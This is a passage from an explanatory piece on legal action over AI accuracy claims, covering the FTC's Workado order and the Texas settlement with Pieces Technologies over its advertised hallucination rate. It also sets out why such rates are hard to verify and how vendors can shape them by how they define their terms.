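The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, notify customers of the order and report to the FTC on its compliance. A vendor would have difficulty meeting the same standard if it tested a medicines assistant's accuracy on general medical questions and advertised the result to a kidney ward.

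Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses a language model to summarize patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement did not include a fine.

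The settlement requires Pieces to explain what a figure of this kind means and how the company calculated it, if it advertises one. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and uses that could harm patients. The settlement does not set a maximum error rate.

Under the rule of three, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. An automated judge could do it faster, but it would be useless unless the company knew how many severe errors the judge misses. Measuring that would require a large number of known severe errors.

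A company can lower its rate of "severe" hallucinations by narrowing the definition of "severe", without changing a single summary. Legal vendors have also been able to choose what they mean by "hallucination". Magesh and colleagues quote one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to use the word only for invented cases and laws, and another who used it for any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. They warn that legal AI companies could break the law by overstating what their products can do. Under the disclosure terms that apply to Pieces, LexisNexis would have had to explain in its advertisements that "hallucination-free" described the links, not the answers.
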